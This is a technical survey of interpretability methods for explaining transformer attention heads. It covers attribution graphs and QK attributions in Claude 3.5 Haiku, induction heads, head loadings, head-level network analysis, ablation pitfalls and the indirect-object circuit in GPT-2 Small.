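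Voronkova and colleagues masked half the tokens in the middle of each programming prompt. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 25.9% to 15.0% for CodeLlama-7B and from 34.8% to 19.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, while most programs remained grammatically valid. They conclude that less attention to the prompt directly causes more errors. But masking also removes half the instructions, and a model with normal attention would make more mistakes without them. Attention knockout, used by Geva and colleagues, would leave the prompt intact and cut only the chosen heads' edges to it.

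## Why a head attends where it does: attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attention knockout can show that an answer depends on an edge, but not why the head attended to that token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production language models. They split attention scores into contributions from pairs of concepts, then changed some of those concepts inside the model. The attention and the answers mostly changed as they expected. However, they studied only a handful of prompts, and their method explains attention scores before softmax, not the final attention weights.

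### Induction heads

One of their prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". To do this by copying, a model has to find the earlier "Aunt" and repeat the word that followed it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this in small models without MLPs, and named them induction heads. The process takes two steps:

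1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Sally" attends to the token before it and records in the residual stream that this token was "Aunt".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" looks for a position whose preceding token was "Aunt". It attends to "Sally" and copies it.

In a model with only one attention layer, the key at "Sally" could not contain anything about the word before it, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two. Their explanation uses only two edges of the attention graph, one from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and one from the second "Aunt" to "Sally".

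They could work this out largely from the weights, because in such small models the attention scores can be computed from the tokens with a few matrix multiplications. In a large model, MLPs transform the vectors between attention layers, so an analyst needs another way to describe what a position contains.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Anthropic's researchers use features to describe why a head attends where it does. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to be active for a recognisable concept, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few of them. The reconstruction error is the part of the vector it fails to rebuild.

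In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool called a transcoder, which learns features that reproduce the output of the MLPs. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model with these features, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, so they added error terms for each prompt to make up the difference.

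They built attribution graphs from these pieces. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. An edge's weight is the activation of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removed about 90% of the nodes and lost about 20% of the explained behaviour.

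The edges add up only if every connection is linear. Attention is not linear, because a feature can change both the attention weights and the content they multiply. Ameisen and colleagues therefore froze the attention weights at their values from the original run, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attribution graph had a strong edge from the "Sally" features to the output "Sally". It showed that the model had copied the name, but not why it had attended to "Sally" instead of another word. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" for the many prompts where the main step is choosing what to attend to.

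### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Before softmax, the score between a query position and a key position is a product of the two residual stream vectors and a fixed matrix. Leaving out the division by √d_k, it is

$$s=x_q^{T}\,W_{QK}\,x_k,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{T}W_K$$

Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so they could write each vector as a sum of features plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

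$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{T}W_{QK}v_j\big)+\text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is its activation at the query position, and b_j is the activation of feature j at the key position. Each term is the contribution of one query feature and one key feature. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them from largest to smallest.

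Suppose the second "Aunt" has one active feature, "the name of an aunt or uncle comes next", with an activation of 2. "Sally" has the features "name of an aunt or uncle" at 3 and "first name" at 1, and the matrix gives both pairs a factor of 0.5. The pairs contribute 3 and 1, so the score is 4. If the only competing position scores 1, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. Without its first feature, "Sally" would also score 1 and its weight would fall to 0.5.

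In many current models, W_QK also depends on the distance between the two tokens, so position affects the score without appearing as a feature. The method needs some adjustment to handle these models.

### From attention weights to head loadings

QK attributions explain why a head attended to a position. To find out what the attention was used for, Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the attribution graph. They call this the head loading:

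$$\text{loading}_h=a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{T}O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\,A^h_{ts}$$

The source feature s and the target feature t have activations a_s and a_t. V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and A^h_ts is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The bracketed term measures how much of the target feature the head would write if it copied the source feature with a weight of 1.

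Suppose two heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For the edge from the feature "Sally" to the feature "say Sally", the bracket is 0.1 for the first head and 1 for the second. If both features have an activation of 1, the loadings are 0.08 and 0.2, so the head with the smaller attention weight contributes more to this edge. The first head might still have a large loading for another pair of features at the same two positions, such as a pair that records grammar.

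An attention weight is one number for each head and pair of positions, while a head loading is one number for each head and pair of *features*. Contribution weights, such as Cunningham and Muça Cirone's, also include the value vector, but they compare it with everything the head writes. A loading measures only the part of the head's output that activates a chosen feature.

Loadings are hard to compute when two features are many layers apart. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information can pass through each layer by any of the heads or by the residual stream, so five layers give 33⁵, or about 39 million, routes, before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The drawback is that edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt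 being studied.

### The "Aunt Sally" prompt

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small set of heads carried most of the connection from "Sally" to the prediction. Their QK attributions combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. The heads that moved "Aunt" to the "Sally" token in the earlier step also relied on content, matching "first name" features in the query with key features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

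To test the account, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The rest of the model could still use the features, including as content to copy. When the researchers removed them from the keys completely, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This test is more specific than a knockout because it checks why the heads attend to "Sally" as well as whether the model needs that attention.

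Actual attention scores combine many such pairs. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The query feature for "Mary" matched the key feature for "token after 'Mary'", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Pairs that mixed these two kinds of feature contributed little, so the head was making at least two separate comparisons at once. The researchers did not examine position, which a model would presumably need to choose between two aunts in the same text.

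### Compensation between heads

To get this effect, Kamath and colleagues had to change the scores in roughly 3% to 10% of heads. They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates by starting to attend to it. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

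A head's loading measures what it contributed in the original run, so it can be large even if removing the head has almost no effect because a later head takes over.

Even with the other heads frozen, several heads still had to change together, so a single behaviour may also be spread across heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had reported preliminary evidence for this earlier in 2025, in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a replacement attention layer in which each feature could use a mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspect that behaviours are spread across heads in this way, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

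Training a model to use sparse attention can reduce the number of heads involved in an edge. Draye and colleagues built attribution graphs for GPT-2 and for a version they trained this way. In one example, an edge depended on more than forty heads in the original model but five in the sparse one. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of an edge.

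### Multiple choice, opposites and true statements

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The first attribution graph showed only that the model copied "B". The researchers hypothesized that a "correct answer" feature activates on "1945" and that heads at the final position attend to this feature.

The QK attributions were consistent with this hypothesis. Query features active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question interacted with "correct answer" features in the keys. The query's constant bias also contributed, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions. The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of answer B and, in other tests, added them to answer A or C. The model's answer changed with the position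 of these features, consistent with the hypothesis. The researchers could not fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid some of the inputs from other tokens.

The antonym prompt is the French phrase "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"), which the model completes with "grand" ("big"). The earlier graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and the researchers suspected that some heads turn a meaning into its opposite. Using head loadings, they confirmed that a limited set of heads carried these edges. When they weakened the "opposite" features in those heads' queries, the model became much less likely to predict "grand" and began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

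In a fourth case, the answer depended on which heads carried the edges. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. For both questions, the relevant edges started from fairly generic features on the word "banana", which did not explain the different answers. But one set of heads, called concordance heads, carried the edges when the colour matched, and another set, called discordance heads, carried them when it did not. "Yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" had the opposite effects.

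When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries, attention moved from the first set to the second and the answer changed to "No". The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the prompt.

### Information Flow Routes

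A year earlier, *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) had found a way to keep only the important edges with much less compute. The method multiplies each attention weight by the value vector, transformed by the head's value and output matrices, then scores the result by ALTI's measure of how close it lies to the attention block's total output. MLPs and the residual stream get edges too. The method starts from the vector that predicts the next token and works down through the layers. At each node, it keeps and follows only the edges whose share of the total exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03.

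When GPT-2 Small had to work out which of two people receives a drink, the routes mostly ran through heads that other researchers had already identified by activation patching. The routes also included several heads outside the circuit found by patching. These heads were about as active on the comparison prompts, so they seem to be useful in general. The method took 5 seconds on 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method.

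Ferrando and Voita also show how much patching results depend on the altered prompt used for comparison. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. If the comparison prompt starts from a year ending in 01, the heads that compare numbers are equally important in both prompts, so they cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other. They are easy to see when the comparison year ends in 00 instead.

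This method also treats the attention weights as constants. It could trace "Sally" from its token to the prediction but, like the first attribution graphs, it would not explain why a head attends where it does. But it needs no trained dictionary of features, so it has no reconstruction errors. The table compares the edges in these methods.

| Quantity | What it connects | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
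| Attention weight | Two positions, in one head | The share of attention after softmax |
| Information Flow Routes edge | Two positions, over all heads | The share of the attention block's output |
| Head loading | Two features, in one head | How much of the target feature the head writes |
| QK attribution | A query feature and a key feature, in one head | Their part of the score before softmax |

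### Competition between positions

A QK attribution describes one pair of positions, but the softmax weight on a position also depends on the scores of the others. In the worked example, "Sally" scored 4 and its rival scored 1. If the rival also scored 4, the weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.95 to 0.5, while its QK attributions stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they had to look for the important rivals by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score, which someone studying one edge at a time would miss.

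Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with the softmax weight itself. They split W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. A signal is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of these directions. Their method, ACC++, removes the strongest signals one at a time, recalculating the whole row of attention weights after each removal, and stops when the chosen weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of a graph.

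Accounting for the competition made the graphs much smaller. For Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, they averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges on the task with two people, down from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges in an earlier version that used a linear approximation to softmax. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal. The descriptions fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

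### Unexplained parts of a score

Every score includes terms with an error, which nobody can read as concepts. In their part of an August 2025 multi-organisation review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that attribution graphs often contain too many errors to trace the important steps. Ameisen and colleagues had measured how well their first graphs predicted the effects of changing features. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions for the whole model were fairly good one layer after a change but got much worse over later layers. Kamath and colleagues used a different kind of dictionary, so these figures may not apply to their graphs.

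Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid a learned dictionary by starting from a concept that the analyst chooses. They collect queries q with keys k⁺ that match on the concept and keys k⁻ that don't, keeping everything else the same. They then calculate

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{+}^{T}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{-}^{T}\big]$$

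The strongest directions of this matrix show where the head encodes the concept. In a small trained head, swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one position to the other. The method could not separate the concepts when the head had too few dimensions to store them separately. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the method shows how much of a score the chosen concepts explain.

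Other researchers replace the attention layers too. OpenMOSS's Complete Replacement Models, dated to February 2026 in the release notes of its dictionary-training package *Llamascopium*, combine transcoders with a substitute for attention called Lorsa. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. It has thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at a time, and each head writes in a single direction.

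By April, anyone could generate these graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The graphs list the query and key features behind each attention node. But Lorsa learns its own query and key matrices, so what causes it to attend to a token may differ from what causes the original model to.

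*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the model's own query and key matrices into simpler parts instead. In one example, two parts of a key matrix respond to opening brackets and similar marks. A matching part of the query matrix seems to respond partly to information about a closing bracket that an earlier attention layer moved to the query position.

Many studies still leave attention unexplained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes the attention patterns, as does the standard Circuit Tracer method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes.

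### Beyond a few prompts

Kamath and colleagues named each head for what it did on the prompt under study, but did not expect that to be its only role. Franco and colleagues found that the circuit varied with the prompt even within one task. In GPT-2 Small it depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording.

Luger and colleagues examined some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads on a wide range of text. None of the examples that most strongly activated the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for example when classifying the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general function, but they checked only a few examples and are not fully convinced.

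They also found induction heads that match something other than the token itself. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contained a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key contained a feature for a line break after that sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied features for Zambia onto the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to link places that don't belong together. An attention graph labelled with tokens doesn't show this, so the edge looks like noise. In 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's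 name to the foreign city 98% of the time. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. When they substituted other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but well below the original. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit the pattern.

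## Networks whose nodes are attention heads

Luger and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads one at a time. A graph whose nodes are heads describes all of a model's heads together, and an analyst can build it before choosing a behaviour to explain. *Transformer Connectomics* builds two such graphs with methods from brain research and looks for groups of heads that work together. The groups match known ones only slightly better than chance. Sorting the heads by layer matches the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small more closely than these groups do.

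### Structural and functional edges

Brain researchers distinguish the fibres that connect two regions from the correlation between the regions' activity. The transformer version makes the same distinction. A structural edge measures how strongly an earlier head A writes in directions that a later head B reads, and it depends only on the weights. For B's queries, the formula is

$$S_Q(A\to B)=\lVert W_{OV}^{A}\,W_{QK}^{B}\rVert_F$$

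W_OV combines a head's value and output matrices, and W_QK combines its query and key matrices. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Similar formulas cover B's keys and values, and the edge's weight is the sum of the three results.

A structural edge shows that a connection is possible, but the model may not use it. Elhage and colleagues' original version of the formula divides by the norms of the two matrices, and this one doesn't. A head with large weights can therefore have strong edges to many heads even if the directions match no better than usual.

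Functional edges come from running the model on ordinary text. At every token, the researchers measure the length of the vector that each head adds to the residual stream. The edge between two heads is the correlation between these lengths across tokens. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so the main version first subtracts the part of each length that the stream's own length predicts. Two heads can still correlate without exchanging information, for example because both attend to an attention sink at the same tokens and so write little there.

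### Communities

A community is a group of nodes with more edge weight between them than their degrees would lead one to expect. Modularity measures how well a division into communities captures this:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{w_c}{w}-\gamma\left(\frac{k_c}{2w}\right)^2\right]$$

Here w is the total edge weight, w_c is the weight inside community c, and k_c is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The number γ is normally 1, and higher values favour smaller communities.

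Suppose six heads form two triangles joined by a single edge, and all seven edges have a weight of 1. Each triangle contains three edges and has a total degree of 7, so dividing the heads into the two triangles gives a modularity of Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six heads in one community gives 0. The researchers applied the Louvain algorithm to the positive functional edges. The algorithm starts with every node in its own community and merges nodes as long as modularity rises.

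They used purity to compare communities with known groups of heads. Purity is the share of heads that fall in the community containing most of their group. It is 100% if every head is in the same community, so a high value means little without a baseline. For that baseline, they repeated each comparison 10,000 times with shuffled labels.

### Heads that share keys and values

In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 heads with their own queries but only eight sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads shares one set. The researchers predicted that both graphs would reflect these groups.

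The structural result for edges into keys and values was nearly certain because the heads in a group share the matrices that define those edges. The functional result was less certain. Functional edges had an average strength of 0.36 within groups and 0.18 between heads of different groups in the same layer. Communities had a purity of 79.5%, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled heads within each layer.

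The difference was about 16 standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. On average, 3.2 of a group's four heads were in the same community, compared with 2.7 after shuffling. The difference also may not reflect anything the model learned, because heads with the same value matrix would probably have correlated outputs even with random weights. An untrained Llama would be the natural control.

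### The indirect-object circuit

The test on GPT-2 Small used a circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had traced by intervention. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, here "Mary". GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

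The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced one head's contribution to chosen later components with its contribution when the sentence contains three unrelated names, then measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell.

1. Patching the paths to the output identified three *name movers* in layers 9 and 10, counting from 0. They attend to "Mary" and copy it.
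2. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four *S-inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8. They attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name.
3. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified heads that detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John".

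The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two heads lower the model's preference for the right name. Removing all three name movers reduced that preference by only 5%, because eight other heads take over the copying.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. They used averages because later components may rely on a head's usual output, and setting it to zero gave noisy results. The circuit is still incomplete, because a search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original preference. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a task about coloured objects shares about 78% of its most important heads with this one, so the circuit isn't specific to this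 kind of sentence.

### Recovering the circuit from activity

The functional communities in *Transformer Connectomics* had a purity of 0.81 to 0.85 for the circuit's seven classes, compared with about 0.66 for shuffled labels, a gain of four or five heads out of 26. A GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.70. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is a stricter measure, because it is 0 if all heads are in one community and 1 if communities and classes match exactly. NMI was 0.37 to 0.41 for the trained model, about 0.17 for shuffled labels and 0.05 for random weights.

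These baselines don't account for depth. Heads in the same class tend to be in the same or neighbouring layers, and functional edges are especially strong within a layer. Shuffling labels among all 26 heads breaks up the grouping by layer as well as by function.

Simply dividing GPT-2 Small's 12 layers into three blocks of four puts 23 of the 26 published heads in the block that contains most of their class. The resulting purity of 0.88 and NMI of 0.57 are both higher than the activity graph's scores. The communities may still contain information beyond depth, but a fair test of this would shuffle labels only between heads in nearby layers.

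### Structure and activity compared

The researchers also compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. The two models' graphs looked very different, so the number and size of the layers don't determine the graphs. The models also differ in their training data, tokenizer, optimiser and way of representing position, and the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Comparing two copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points would show how much the graphs vary by chance.

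Over all forward connections, the correlation between structural and functional edges was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even in Llama, structural edges account for only about 0.6% of the variance in functional edges. The correlation should be higher if models used their strongest structural connections most.

The correlation was sometimes higher within parts of a model, reaching 0.40 in Pythia's early layers and 0.20 in GPT-2's middle and late layers, but it was −0.07 in Pythia's late layers. The researchers conclude that the profile by depth is more informative than the overall figure. Both graphs may also be poor measures of communication. Structural edges mix direction with the size of the weights, while functional edges record only how much heads write, not what they write.

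*A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* found no significant correlation, across 30 vision models, between how closely a model's token attention graphs resembled human brain networks and how accurately the model classified images (0.27, p = 0.16).

### Better structural edges

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed the effect of weight size. (This is Richard Zhe Wang; Kevin Wang led the work on the indirect-object circuit.) The strength of a connection is

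$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where W is the matrix with which one component writes and R the matrix with which another reads. If the directions are random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, 55% of connections into keys were at least two standard deviations above this level and 34% were at least two below it. Many heads therefore avoid the directions that others read. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% of connections were that far from chance on either side.

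Wang compared each of GPT-2 Small's 28,512 possible connections between heads with others of the same type and distance, kept the 1,051 strongest, and found five communities in the resulting network. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that behaved as induction heads. The model normally predicts a random string better the second time it appears. Replacing the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of that improvement. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

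The community therefore contains most of what the model needs for copying, but the random sets are a weak comparison because replacing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%. To show that the other 25 members belong together, Wang would have to compare the community with sets made of the same five induction heads and 25 random heads.

The choice of measure also changes which edges appear. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that measures like C mostly reflect a few strong directions. Their alternative measures only how much two heads' directions overlap, regardless of strength. If each head uses 64 independent directions and the two share exactly ten, with the rest at right angles, the score is 10. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two measures had rank correlations of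 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19. Selecting pairs this way itself lowers the correlation, but graphs of only the strongest edges would still look quite different under the two measures. The 20 strongest edges on the overlap measure linked more heads from the indirect-object circuit than the 20 strongest on the other measure.

### Communities that are not circuits

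*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether heads that are active together also work together. Xu grouped heads that tended to concentrate their attention on the same prompts, then zeroed one group and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing five random sets of the same size. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, removing the group did more damage on at least one measure than removing random heads.

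In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, the grouping matched known types of head better than chance by three standard deviations. But removing the chosen group improved the model's predictions, so a statistically significant community of heads is not necessarily a circuit.

One of the positive results is also weak, because removing heads from a model that can barely do a task shows little about how it does the task. Before Xu removed any heads, OLMo 1B was right only 1% of the time on repeated strings. Its prediction loss was 9.5, while guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens would give 10.8.

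### What zeroing a head removes

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026) shows that a common way of coding head ablation removes a small part of every head's contribution instead of removing one head. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768, then multiplies the list by an output matrix that mixes the heads' numbers together. The common code zeroes 64 numbers after this multiplication, but removing one head requires zeroing that head's 64 numbers before it.

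On a task where GPT-2 Small had to repeat the fourth word of a list, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.057, and the methods shared none of their five most important heads.

GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of a set of sums, so accuracy could fail to reflect damage. The study therefore measured damage by the log-probability of the right answer.

With the correct method, the study used half of the copying prompts to choose the five most important heads and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. The five heads clearly affect copying, but the evidence that they affect copying more than they affect arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker in a larger run (p = 0.27).

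Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and none is among the induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Later layers all build on the output of early heads, so removing an early head can disrupt many tasks, while other heads may compensate for a missing induction head. The study also replaced the outputs of removed heads with zero instead of their average, which may have exaggerated the effect of removing heads with a large constant output. Ablation can therefore show that a model depends on a head without showing what the head does.

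### Graphs of patching effects

Another approach builds the graph from interventions. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, used points in GPT-2 Small's residual stream as nodes, one for each layer and token position. They altered a prompt, restored the original activity at one node, and recorded how much the right answer's score recovered. In their main graphs, an edge is the correlation between two nodes' effects across prompts.

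They then trained classifiers to identify the task and type of alteration that produced each graph. The table compares two graph representations with the raw list of patching effects and with simple features of the prompt's wording. Guessing would score 0.50 with two types and 0.25 with four.

| Types to distinguish | Prompt wording | Raw effects | Signs of individual edges | Local graph patterns |
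|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with different name counts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Two, with matched name counts | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four, from two tasks | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Four, from three tasks | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The graphs never outperformed the raw effects, even though listing the edges took 14,280 numbers and the raw effects took only 120. In the first comparison, counting names in the prompt was enough, while a graph neural network trained on those graphs scored only 0.61.

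Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also checked some edges by patching two nodes together. Restoring the first node of a strongly correlated pair changed activity at the second about three times as much as it did in random pairs. But the extra effect on the answer was no larger for strongly correlated pairs (0.02, against 0.07 for random pairs, with wide variation), so strong correlation didn't identify the routes that mattered most for the answer.

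### Learning to predict circuits

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict which connections between heads and MLPs belong to a circuit. They needed models with known circuits, so they used small transformers trained to follow the steps of simple programs. They used 25 cases to choose one of 46 designs, then tested it on 16 others.

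The chosen network had a median AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.926 without messages between connections. Graph structure helped more when the predicted circuit could be no larger than the true one. The network then found a median of 46% of the true connections with messages and 30% without. In one design, however, letting every component exchange messages with every other worked as well as following the model's actual connections.

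Older methods that analyse each task separately did as well or better. ACDC, the automated patching method, found 56% of the true connections under the same size limit, and a method based on gradients found 58%. Across all cut-offs, ACDC had a median AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.945 for Tan and colleagues' network. The network's potential advantage is that, once trained, it can analyse a new task without a separate search, but Tan and colleagues have not yet tested it on ordinary language models.
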